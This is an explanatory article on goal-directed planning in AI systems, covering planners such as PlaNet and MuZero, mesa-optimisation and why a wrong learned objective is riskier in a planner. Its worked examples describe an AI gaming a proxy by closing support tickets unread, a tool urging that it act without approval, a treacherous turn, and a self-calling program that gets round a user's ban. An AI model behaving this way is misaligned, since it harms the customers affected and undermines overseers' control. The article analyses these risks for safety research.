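# Goal-directed planning in AI systems and the safety of optimising a learned objective at run time

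## What planning at run time is

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting what they will lead to. A planner generates candidate plans, predicts the result of each, scores the results against an objective and acts on the plan with the best score. Chess programs have worked this way for decades, using rules and scoring formulas that programmers wrote by hand. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the results, and in some systems to score them too, so the same method can steer a robot arm or play a video game without anyone supplying the rules.

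Run time is when people use a trained system, as opposed to when its designers train it. It is also called inference time or decision time. Planning at run time raises its own safety question because the system searches for plans and chooses the one that scores highest on its objective. If that objective was learned in training, the designers may not know exactly which plans will score highly. Many AI systems don't do this kind of search. In its simplest use, a language model produces text that is likely given its training data, without scoring the consequences of that text.

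### The parts of a planner

For a robot arm that has to lift a cup, the *state* is the actual situation, including the positions of the arm and the cup and how fast they are moving. The controller usually receives only an *observation* of the state, such as a camera image. An *action* is a command, such as "move the gripper two centimetres to the left".

A *policy* is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines it as a mapping from the history of observations and actions, together with the task, to a probability distribution over the next action. The policy is often a neural network that outputs an action in one pass. A complete planning procedure also counts as a policy under this definition, because it takes in observations and outputs actions.

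A *world model* predicts what will follow from an action. The world models in this section take the current state and a candidate action as input and return a predicted next state. Many of them work in a latent space, where an encoder network compresses each image into a list of numbers and the model predicts the next list instead of the next image. The term is loose, as Zhu points out, and some authors apply it to video generators that continue a clip with no information about the actions being taken. Such a generator averages over the behaviour in its training clips, which limits its use for comparing actions.

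Two parts remain. The *objective* assigns scores to predicted outcomes, and the *search procedure* determines which candidate plans get a score at all.

### The core computation

In symbols, a planner at time $t$ looks for

$$a^{*}_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \sum_{k=t}^{t+H-1} r(\hat{s}_k, a_k), \qquad \hat{s}_t = s_t,\quad \hat{s}_{k+1} = f(\hat{s}_k, a_k)$$

Here $f$ is the world model, $r$ is the reward for a single step, $H$ is the horizon (the number of steps the planner looks ahead), and the hats mark predictions. For each candidate sequence of $H$ actions, the planner starts from the present state, feeds the actions through the model one at a time, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then chooses the sequence with the highest total, or the highest expected total if the model's predictions are probabilistic.

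The planner then carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes the result, and plans again from there. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. *Physics-Informed Model and Hybrid Planning for Efficient Dyna-Style Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that errors compound because each prediction after the first starts from the slightly wrong one before it. The planner therefore discards the rest of the plan and uses a new observation to reset the error.

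A common variation, given in *Gradient-based Planning with World Models* (2023), adds a *value* function to the end of the sum. This function estimates all the reward still to come after step $H$, so that a short search can take account of distant consequences. Robot planners often drop the running total and score only the last predicted state, by its distance from a goal. Minimising this distance is the same as maximising its negative.

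Choosing $H$ involves a trade-off. According to *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which applied this kind of planning to real robot arms, predictions get less accurate the further ahead they run, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With ten possible actions per step, twelve steps allow a trillion sequences. But a very short horizon fails whenever the way to the goal leads away from it at first. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues put a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its target. Planners with small world models left the arm stuck on the wrong side. Larger models could plan a way round once their training had included predictions ten steps long.

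Since nobody can score a trillion sequences for each movement, practical planners differ mainly in how they decide which ones to try.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method suits continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, used it in PlaNet, an agent that controlled simulated bodies (a pole on a cart, a running cheetah) from camera images. PlaNet has no policy network, so each action comes out of a new search:

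1. Set up a bell curve for each action in a 12-step plan, centred on zero with a variance of one.
2. Draw 1,000 action sequences at random from these curves.
3. Run each sequence through the learned world model and add up the rewards that a learned reward model predicts along the way.
4. Keep the 100 sequences with the highest totals, and refit the centre and width of every curve to those 100.
5. Go back to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
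6. Carry out the centre of the first curve as the real action. After the next observation, start again from curves centred on zero.

In the first round the sequences are nearly random. Some happen to push the cart in a useful direction and score a little better than the rest, so the planner samples the second round from around them. After ten rounds the planner has scored 10,000 predicted futures to choose one movement.

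The search uses only the score that the model gives each sequence. *Bilinear World Models* (2026) describes this as treating the learned world model as a black box. This makes the method easy to attach to any model, but also slow. *V-JEPA 2* reports 16 seconds per action on a single graphics card, with 800 candidates, ten rounds and a horizon of one step. A video-generation model in the same role took four minutes with a tenth as many candidates. The planners in *RoboJEPA*, whose largest world model has 8 billion parameters, produce a multi-step plan in several seconds by spreading the search over multiple processors.

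### Monte Carlo tree search in MuZero

For board games, which have discrete moves, the standard method is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates the search on the promising branches. DeepMind's AlphaZero ran this search with a simulator that contained the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced the simulator with a learned model.

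MuZero's model consists of three functions. A representation function turns the recent board positions or screen images into a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy (a probability for each move) and a value. Training penalises only errors in the predicted rewards, policies and values, so the hidden state can take any form that makes those predictions accurate, even one that doesn't resemble a board.

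The search consists of many short passes, called simulations, and each has three stages.

*Selection.* Start at the present position and walk down the existing tree, at each point following the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, $P$ is the probability that the policy gave it, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N(s)$ is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. In the published formula, $c$ grows with the number of visits, but it stays close to 1.25 in searches of MuZero's usual size. Suppose move A has a prior probability of 0.8, 60 visits and an average value of 0.50, while move B has a prior of 0.2, 20 visits and an average of 0.55. The formula gives about 0.65 for A and 0.66 for B, so the next simulation tries B. B's bonus shrinks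 as its visits accumulate, so the search keeps choosing B only if its average value is high enough.

Expansion happens when the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The search calls the dynamics function once to get the position's hidden state and reward, calls the prediction function once to get its policy and value, and then adds the position to the tree.

In the *backup* step, the search goes back up the path. For each move, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average $Q$ with the rewards predicted further down plus the value at the end.

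MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It then chose a move at random, with probability proportional to how often the search had visited each one, so a single overestimate on a branch the search hardly explored had little effect on the choice. Without being given the rules, it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record for the average score over 57 Atari games.

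### Optimisation during training and at run time

MuZero contains two optimisations that are easy to confuse in discussions of AI safety. During training, gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its outputs. It moves the predicted policy toward the visit counts that the search produced, the predicted reward toward the observed reward, and the predicted value (in board games) toward the final result. At run time the weights stay fixed, and the search optimises over moves to choose an action.

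Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much run-time search contributes by taking fully trained networks and changing only the amount of search. In Go, a network trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds kept getting stronger with searches up to a hundred times longer, and kept pace with AlphaZero, which uses a perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains were small. They levelled off at around 100 simulations, and performance slipped slightly after that. The paper suggests this was probably because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. The benefit of more search therefore depends on how accurate the model is.

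In the same Atari tests, MuZero also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without search. By the end of training, the network had apparently learned much of what the search had been finding. Dreamer-style agents are designed to act without search. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them, they train a policy on trajectories that a world model generates, and at run time the policy outputs an action directly. A system can therefore train with a world model and do no explicit planning at run time, though its behaviour still depends heavily on how good that model was.

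### Where the objective sits

An engineer can write the objective by hand. In *RoboJEPA*, the score is a simple distance between the predicted final state and a photograph of the finished task. This objective is only partly hand-written, because the distance compares features from a trained encoder, so what counts as close depends on what the encoder learned.

The objective can also be a trained model. PlaNet's reward model is a network fitted to the rewards the agent received in earlier episodes. When MuZero plays Go, the rules determine who wins, but a search from an early position stops long before the game ends, so it compares learned estimates of the outcome.

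A third place for the goal is a prompt, where its effect depends on what the model learned about the prompt's words in training. Zholus and colleagues tested their planner and $\pi_{0.5}$, a policy network that takes its task as a text instruction. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials and in none of the trials that asked it to lift an object. The largest RoboJEPA model, working from goal images, succeeded in 27% and 50% respectively. The two systems were trained differently, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly. They guess that $\pi_{0.5}$ failed at lifting because verbs such as "lift" are rare in the robot data, which consists mostly of pick-and-place.

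Finally, an objective may be implicit in a network's weights, with no separate component to inspect. It is hard to establish whether a given network has such an objective, and the answer depends on what "optimising" means.

### Optimisers and learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an *optimiser*. An optimiser is a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function, and that explicitly represents that function inside itself.

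Their example of something that fails the test is a bottle cap. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, and one could describe it as maximising the amount of water inside. But no search takes place in the cap. Its designer searched among possible ways to close a bottle. An image classifier is generally similar, since training optimised it to make few errors and it performs no optimisation of its own. On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined by watching its behaviour.

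PlaNet clearly meets the definition because it searches over action sequences and has an inspectable reward model. MuZero meets it when it runs 800 simulations. With a single simulation, the same weights choose the move without an explicit search, and we can't tell whether the definition applies without knowing what the network computes internally.

Training could produce a *learned optimiser*, a network that runs a search no engineer designed. Gradient descent searches over possible networks, and a network that itself runs a search might do well on the training task. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimiser and the learned optimiser a *mesa-optimiser*, from the Greek for "below". They argued that mesa-optimisers were possible because engineers had already built tree search into a network called TreeQN, and other groups had shown that recurrent networks can learn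 optimisation algorithms. Evidence of planning inside networks trained without a separate world model came later.

A mesa-optimiser would have an objective that no programmer specified. The objective would be whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, and it could differ from the training objective in ways that only show up outside training. This is the "inner alignment" problem. The "outer" problem is choosing a training objective that matches what people want. The definition's proponents worry about a system that pushes the world in a coherent and unsafe direction, and they assume that internal search is enough to produce this behaviour. They acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

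## Why a wrong objective matters more to a planner than to a pattern completer

Even if a system can do such harm without searching, there is a simple reason to expect that search makes a mistaken objective more costly. The argument compares a planner with a *pattern completer*, a system that produces the output that is likely given its training data without scoring what the output will lead to. It has four premises:

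1. A pattern completer's behaviour stays near what its training data made likely.
2. A planner computes its actions from its objective and its world model, so it can find actions that no one has demonstrated.
3. An error in the objective therefore directs new behaviour.
4. Better prediction and better search make that behaviour more effective without correcting the error.

If the four premises hold, the same error in the objective does more damage in a planner than in a pattern completer, and the damage grows as the planner improves. All four need qualifying, especially the first.

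### A support desk scored on closed tickets

Suppose a company uses an AI system to handle customer-support tickets and scores it by how many it closes in a day. The managers want customers' problems solved, so the count of closed tickets is a proxy. The system has three possible plans for the day. The numbers are invented, and "true value" stands for what the managers care about.

| Plan | Tickets closed (the score) | True value | How often human staff do this |
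|---|---|---|---|
| A: work through every ticket properly | 20 | 20 | 90% |
| B: answer only the easy tickets | 30 | 15 | 9.9% |
| C: close the whole queue unread | 200 | −200 | 0.1% |

An imitator copies the staff, choosing each plan as often as they do. Its expected true value is

$$0.9 \times 20 + 0.099 \times 15 + 0.001 \times (-200) \approx 19.3$$

A planner compares the scores 20, 30 and 200 and picks plan C, which scores highest but has a true value of −200. It would pick C, closing tickets without reading them, even if no member of staff had ever done so, as long as its world model predicted that the tickets would end up closed.

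The world model correctly predicts that plan C will close 200 tickets. A worse planner would do less harm. If its search missed C, it would choose B, and the managers might see nothing wrong for months.

With a correct objective, the planner would choose A every day and get 20, slightly more than the imitator. The large loss depends on an assumption missing from the four premises, namely that some untried or rarely tried plan scores very well and does great harm. If B were the worst plan with a high score, the planner would fall only 4.3 short of the imitator. The assumption is plausible for many proxies, because people choose a proxy that tracks what they want across ordinary behaviour and have no reason to check it outside that range. For example, the number of closed tickets is a fair measure of work as long as people read each ticket before closing it.

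The game of Go provides a real example for premise 2. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern describes how DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict moves in recorded human games. Training by self-play then took it from professional to superhuman strength and let it explore positions that weren't in the human records. Much of this exploration happened in training, so it is only partly evidence about search at run time. The objective, winning the game, was also exactly what the designers wanted, so unfamiliar moves were an advantage.

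### Selection and control

The ticket planner can examine plan C without carrying it out. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, calls this kind of optimisation *selection*. A selection process can generate any option in its search space and get feedback on it, and only the final choice counts. Demski calls the other kind *control*. A heat-seeking missile is an example, because it has one flight and every adjustment affects where it can go next. A later post, *Control vs Selection*, describes a hypothetical device that would reach the same target by selection. It could teleport its owner to any point in space and back, so the owner could try places until one contained the target.

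Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser only in terms of selection, which Demski thinks leaves out systems that matter. A thermostat corrects the temperature through a feedback loop. A plant resembles a very complex thermostat and achieves complicated things with no visible target stored inside it. A guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and still compute its course from a formula, without search. A chess program combines control and selection, since it can't take back a move in the real game but chooses each one by selecting among imagined continuations. Demski considers search inside a controller the best way known to build a powerful controller, but suspects that systems become "agent-like" before that stage.

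Controllers without search can also have wrong targets. A thermostat set to 35 degrees overheats the room, and it keeps the boiler running if someone opens a window to cool down. But it cannot discover an unfamiliar method of heating, because it can only switch the boiler on or off. Demski accepts that control without search could produce severe misalignment, though not an explicitly planned "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it has a chance to stop. Demski adds that nobody understands learned optimisers well enough to be confident of this.

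Demski also distinguishes how well a planner works as a selector, finding a high-scoring option within its world model, from how well it works as a controller, achieving its objective in the real environment. The ticket planner does perfectly on both measures, since it finds the top option and then actually closes 200 tickets. Its only failure is that it doesn't do what the managers wanted, which neither measure includes, so premise 4 is hard to escape by improving the planner alone.

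The line between selection and control isn't sharp. When testing each option takes more resources, a selection process can test fewer options, and in the extreme it must commit to one untested choice, as a controller does. Demski tries several definitions, finds counterexamples to each, and concludes by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system.

### Policies trained on a wrong reward

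Premise 1 describes a system that learned by copying. The premise fails for many systems that learned from rewards, even if they do no search at run time. Suppose the company trains its support policy by trial and error in a simulated office, with tickets closed as the reward. About once in a thousand simulated days, the policy happens to close the whole queue unread and receives a reward of 200. Training makes that behaviour more likely each time it is rewarded, until the policy does little else. In use, the policy closes every ticket unread without comparing plans, and the true value is −200, the same as the planner's.

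A wrong objective can therefore do serious harm without run-time search. In this case the search took place during training, and the policy's weights hold the result.

Still, it matters when the search happens. If the ticket software gains a button after training that archives the entire queue, and archived tickets count as closed, a planner whose world model covers the button can choose it on the first day. The trained policy has not learned to use the button and may generalise to it, but nothing in how it works requires it to search for new ways to close tickets.

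This also affects what testing can reveal. The policy already closes tickets unread when training ends, so a test on an ordinary day will probably expose the error. A planner can pass every test if the harmful plan only becomes available later. However, a company that finds the error can edit the planner's score and change its next decision, whereas it would have to retrain the policy. This advantage disappears if the planner's objective is implicit in a network's weights.

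### Predictors that write about people with goals

A language model trained only to predict text looks like the safest case for premise 1, although human text is full of people pursuing goals, and a good predictor has to continue their plans convincingly. The pseudonymous writer janus therefore proposed calling such models *simulators*, an idea Scott Alexander explains in *Janus' Simulators* on Astral Codex Ten. On this view, the model is a general rule for continuing text, and the characters it writes are *simulacra*. The laws of physics govern both players in a chess match without favouring either. Likewise, a model can write a smuggler's plan in one passage and a customs officer's in the next without having the goals of either.

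The training method gives some support to this view. It adjusts the model to raise the probability of the word that came next in an existing text. The model's output doesn't change which text it is trained on afterwards, so this training doesn't reward it for influencing anything. Prediction training gives the model no direct incentive to make the world more predictable, which a model with the goal of accurate prediction might try to do.

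Critics object that the word "simulator" suggests too much about what happens inside the model, because predicting a text often takes different work from writing it. An author can multiply two prime numbers and write the product first and the factors after it. A model that sees only the product has to factor it to predict what comes next. Defenders reply that the simulator view describes how a text develops as the model adds one word after another, not the mechanism behind each word. The objection still shows that a predictor that stays near the data isn't limited to human abilities, since the ideal prediction may be harder than anything the writer did.

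A predictor isn't restricted to typical behaviour, because the prompt decides which part of the data is relevant. Suppose a user gives the ticket imitator a daily log that begins "Tickets closed: 200" and asks it to fill in how the day went. The staff closed 200 tickets only on days when they followed plan C, so a perfect predictor will describe plan C every time. If the log says only that more than 25 tickets were closed, the predictor will describe plan B 99% of the time and plan C 1% of the time. Carrying out those answers gives an expected true value of about 12.9, compared with 19.3 for the ordinary imitator. The model compares no plans in either case, but the user has selected for the proxy by asking what goes with a high score.

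Some engineers use this deliberately. Gwern points to the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes a desired total reward as part of its input and predicts the actions that go with it. Premise 1 should therefore say that a pattern completer stays near what its data made likely *given the prompt*. An ordinary prompt leads to ordinary behaviour, but some prompts elicit the rarest and worst behaviour in the data.

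*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes how training could, over many rounds, favour computations that make the world's text more like their own output, even though each round rewards only prediction. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Thousands of people learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which developers then collect to train the next model. If that model contains the computation that produced the explanation, training will reinforce it. This case is hypothetical, and the selection would happen slowly, between models. Still, it means that whether training creates an incentive to influence the world depends on where the data comes from.

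Most chatbots are trained on human ratings as well as on prediction, so they are partly imitators and partly policies trained on rewards. As Astral Codex Ten explains, raters reward good answers and punish bad ones, and the model gradually produces more of the kind they reward. One reading is that this teaches the model to play a helpful assistant consistently. But the ratings are still a training objective, and if the raters make systematic mistakes, the model can learn to give the answers they wrongly reward.

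### Tools and agents

A system can plan without acting on the plan. Holden Karnofsky, whose essay Gwern quotes at length, uses Google Maps as an example. It scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one, which the driver can take or ask to replace. Karnofsky calls this kind of system a *tool*, whereas an *agent* would do the same calculation and then carry out the result.

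Google Maps still counts as a planner, but it does not carry out its plans. In the ticket example, a tool like this would show the managers "Close all 200 tickets unread" at the top of a list, and they would refuse because they would consider the true value that the score left out. Premise 3 is therefore about systems whose plans go ahead without an effective check.

Gwern doubts that human review will last as a check. The more people trust a tool, the less they examine its answers, and a summary may leave out the drawback that would have changed their minds. Review also takes time. If a human takes up half the time of each decision, speeding up the machine can at most double the overall speed, which is why trading firms that depend on speed can't involve many people in their decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves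 and later picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won by exploiting the mistakes of the opposing team's human.

His second argument is that agents learn better than tools do, because they can choose which examples to study or which experiments to run instead of having to accept a fixed dataset. A model trained only on experts' records may not learn what to do in the worst situations, because the experts avoided them. The argument is good but limited, since choosing one's own training examples is very different from acting freely in the world. Automated trading systems act without anyone approving each order, but their owners tightly limit the orders they can place. Most of a system's ability may also come from prediction on static data, with only a small component for taking actions. Even if there is pressure toward agents, it may not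 lead to agents with unlimited options.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book warning against superhuman AI, goes further than Gwern. It claims that training an AI system to be more effective tends to make it "more driven", whatever the engineers intended. The page's examples of models taking unexpected initiative show that this can happen, but they don't establish how regularly it does.

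A tool may also recommend that it be allowed to act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* considers a request for the best plan to reach a goal with the means available. The AI system is one of those means, and perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it act. At the support desk, the system might suggest that it close tickets without approval. The argument applies only to a tool that searches widely over plans and scores them solely by the goal. It doesn't apply to Google Maps, which searches only over routes.

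Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, tries to reach a similar result with no planner at the start. The post imagines a highly capable language model with no memory between calls, no wishes of its own and only about ten seconds' worth of human thought per step. A user asks how to get many paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it writes a short program that does the following:

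1. Call the language model and ask for a list of ideas.
2. For each idea, call the model again and ask for code to implement it.
3. Run the code.

The user in the story does not run the program. Veedrac describes what might happen if someone did. The program's calls to the model might produce better programs, which would make further calls, until the whole system was pursuing paperclips efficiently. No part of the model had to want this. The model was good at answering questions, and a program that tries many ideas is a good answer to this one. If the user forbids the model to call itself, it can suggest getting another model and calling that.

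Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, and that agents are simply an effective tool that is available. In this argument, search happens in the training that built the model and in the program that the model proposes, and the model itself doesn't need to search at run time.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complains that Veedrac started with an intuition and made it look like an argument. The commenter also rejects a claim they attribute to the post, that how agent-like a system is has nothing to do with its power to optimise. The criticism is partly fair, because the story doesn't show that a predictor would be likely to write this program, and the growth from a three-step loop to an effective organisation depends on a long series of successful improvements. The model also answers well because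 its makers tuned it to be helpful, so it is more than a pure predictor.

Once someone runs the loop, the program generates ideas and acts on them, even if every call to the model is pattern completion. If the program also predicts how well each idea will work and uses those predictions to choose between them, the model and program together are a planner. The four premises therefore apply to the whole arrangement of model, program and permissions, and inspecting the model alone could miss the search. Refusing to run the code matters just as much, though Veedrac accepts that it would be harder to refuse an intelligent agent that was actively trying to get the code run.

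### A table that matches a planner

A philosophical objection is that planning can't be what matters, because a large enough table of responses could match any planner. The table would list the action the planner would have chosen after every possible history of observations. It would close the same 200 tickets and do the same harm without predicting or scoring anything.

This is correct, and it means that harm depends on what a system does, however it computes its actions. But someone has to fill in the table. If a queue holds 50 tickets in order and each can be one of ten types, there are $10^{50}$ possible queues, and human examples could cover only a tiny fraction of them. To fill in the rest with the planner's choices, the builder would have to run the planner, or something equivalent, on each one. The search would then have happened before run time, as it does for a policy trained on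 rewards.

Real networks fall between a lookup table and a planner. When MuZero played Atari games well with almost no search, its policy network was extending what it had learned from earlier searches to new screens. How far such stored behaviour extends has to be measured for each network. Observing behaviour in familiar cases isn't enough, because a lookup table and a planner can agree on every case in a test and differ on the next one.

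The two also tend to fail differently on unfamiliar cases. A copied policy given a ticket in an unknown language may close it by mistake, or make some other mistake, whereas the planner's errors all favour a higher score. The copied policy's scattered mistakes still harm customers, but nothing in its computation searches for the highest-scoring mistake and repeats it.

### Harms that a planner can foresee

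Planning can also prevent harm. Suppose the staff usually tell customers with connection problems to restart their equipment, but a faulty update now makes any device that restarts stop working. An imitator that learned from ordinary days may still give the usual advice. A planner whose world model includes the fault can predict that restarting would break the device and avoid recommending it, even though no one has shown it such a day. It relies on the same ability to find undemonstrated actions that premise 2 treats as a source of danger.

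The planner avoids the harm only if the harm lowers its score. Suppose that 190 of the 200 customers in plan C reopen their tickets within a week. This doesn't affect the plan's score if the planner is scored on tickets closed today. If the company instead counts tickets that are still closed after a week, C's score falls to 10. A planner that predicts the reopened tickets will reject C and choose B, which scores 30 and has a true value of 15. Better prediction prevents the disaster here because the revised objective excludes reopened tickets. But B is still the wrong plan, and no further improvement in prediction will lead the planner to A, because the score still gives no extra credit for solving difficult problems.

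Premise 4 therefore needs to be narrower. Better prediction corrects mistakes about how to get a high score, including mistakes that would have hurt people, but it doesn't correct omissions in the score itself.

### How far the search departs from familiar behaviour

Planners and pattern completers differ in degree. Suppose the ticket planner may consider only plans that the staff follow at least 1% of the time. It can't choose C, so it picks B and gets a true value of 15. If the cut-off is 10%, only A remains, and the planner gets 20. The objective is as wrong in both cases as it was when the planner got −200, but the search could not go as far from familiar behaviour.

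Even if someone corrected the objective, the restricted planner would never find an untried plan with a true value of 60. People build planners largely to find plans like that.

Existing systems differ in the same way. PlaNet's score does not favour actions that have been taken before. MuZero's bonus for likely moves keeps a short search near learned behaviour, but longer searches can move further away. That behaviour comes from MuZero's own games, not from human play. Sampling several answers from a language model and keeping the highest-scoring one is a mild form of search, and its effect depends partly on how many are sampled.

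A defensible version of the argument compares systems with the same error in their objective. The error matters more the further a system's run-time search can move from the behaviour on which people checked the objective, provided that some of the unfamiliar plans score well but do harm, and that no one stops the system from carrying them out. Under this version, a planner restricted to familiar plans can be safer than a policy trained hard on a bad reward. A language model that only predicts text has the same problem as a planner once someone puts it in a loop that scores its suggestions and carries out the best one.

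## World models and planning inside trained networks

A planner is easy to recognise when engineers wrote its search procedure, but it is harder to tell whether a single neural network plans. Engineers often use *model-free* training, which rewards a network for good results without giving it a separate world model or search procedure. The network may still learn to make predictions and compare plans.

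The evidence on this comes from theorems about what a capable agent must know, and from experiments on what trained networks compute.

### Whether competence requires a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good at many different multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such a model, because a system can keep looking at the world itself.

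The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and these probabilities never change. Every state must be reachable from every other state. The agent sees the complete state, takes a goal as input, and always chooses the same action given the same history and goal.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state on the next step, or to reach it eventually. Several of these can form a sequence, and the number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault.

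The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a *regret bound*, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ of depth $n$ or less,

$$P(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If the best possible policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must succeed at least 72% of the time.

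A researcher can work out how the environment behaves from the choices of any such agent. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that sometimes releases a ball, and the researcher wants to know how often. The researcher offers the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- press the red button, then pull the lever 100 times and get at most $k$ balls;
- press the blue button, then pull the lever 100 times and get more than $k$ balls.

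The robot has to commit with its first action. If the lever releases a ball 30% of the time, a perfect agent presses blue when $k$ is 10, because more than 10 balls is very likely, and red when $k$ is 50. By trying every value of $k$, the researcher finds that the robot switches at about 30 and concludes, without looking inside the robot, that the probability is about 0.3.

Repeating this for every state and action gives an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

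$$|\hat{P} - P| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the lever, the error is at most 0.065 with a perfect agent at goals of depth 101. With an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.20 at the same depth and at most 0.02 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals therefore needs accurate knowledge to succeed as often as it does.

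The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lever had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the machine, the error bound at depth 101 would be 0.0045 even for a perfect agent, more than four times the probability being estimated. An agent could satisfy the theorem while knowing very little about unlikely accidents.

The theorem also holds only for agents that can pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

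They tested the recovery method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, so the theorem did not guarantee that the method would work on them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the theorem needs $\delta$ to be below one half, because at $\delta = 0.5$ the robot in the lever example can satisfy the bound by tossing a coin to choose its button. Exactly one of the two outcomes must happen, so the robot succeeds half the time, whatever the lever does. That is always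 at least half of the best possible rate, even though the robot has no information about the lever. Below that value of $\delta$, an agent that satisfies the bound must have information about its environment even if it randomises, although the estimates converge more slowly than they do for a deterministic agent. Cifuentes also proved a version that requires competence at far fewer goals.

Neither theorem shows that the agent uses a world model to search for plans. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes one. A large enough lookup table would satisfy their assumptions, and a researcher could recover the lever's probability from it, even though the table makes no predictions.

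The theorems also exclude many situations that matter for safety. They require every state to be reachable from every other, but a robot that breaks a cup can't return to the state in which the cup was whole. They don't cover an agent trained for a single fixed goal either, since the proof relies on giving the agent many different goals.

### When training would produce a planner

Training will produce an internal planner only if planning improves the training score and the training method can find one. Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons for and against expecting such planners in 2019.

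The main reason to expect planners is variety in the task. Suppose a training run can apply a fixed amount of optimisation, $P$ bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a network that does $x$ bits of search for itself whenever someone uses it. It spends the rest on tuning habits, and must divide this among $N$ kinds of situation that each need different behaviour. Search at run time doesn't have to be divided, because it works only on the situation that has actually come up. The total for each situation is

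$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As an invented example, suppose the budget $P$ is 10,000 bits and building $x$ bits of search uses $x^2$ of them. With two situations, the best choice is one bit of search, which raises the total for each situation from 5,000 to 5,000.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is 50 bits, which raises the total from 100 to 125. With 200 situations, the best choice is to use the whole budget on search, which raises the total from 50 to 100.

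Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes the situations have nothing in common, but in practice a habit that works in one often helps in others.

Planning can also be a compact way to store behaviour. A method for finding a path through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. Training tends to favour simple networks, so it might produce the general method even from a single maze. Memory also helps, because a network that carries information from one step to the next has more time to search. Learning to predict people may also lead to planning, because a network that had learned to reproduce their plans could reuse the same computation for its own outputs.

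There are also reasons to expect networks to learn habits instead of planning. Simple rules are enough for tasks like noughts and crosses. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on running it once, which leaves plenty for working out good habits in advance. A limit on running time also favours habits. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, most of which have to improve its score. An incomplete planner may be no better than none, in which case gradient descent has no path toward a complete one.

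### Sokoban and extra thinking time

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze, meets most of the conditions that favour planning. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable. There are far too many levels to memorise.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called a DRC ("deep repeated ConvLSTM") on Sokoban levels with four boxes. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The version that later studies examined has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. No part of the network was designed to simulate moves or compare plans.

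Guez and colleagues treated planning as a kind of behaviour. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve when given more time to compute. After a billion training steps, their network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. But a ResNet, a standard image-processing network, solved 96%, so solving new levels doesn't by itself show that a network plans.

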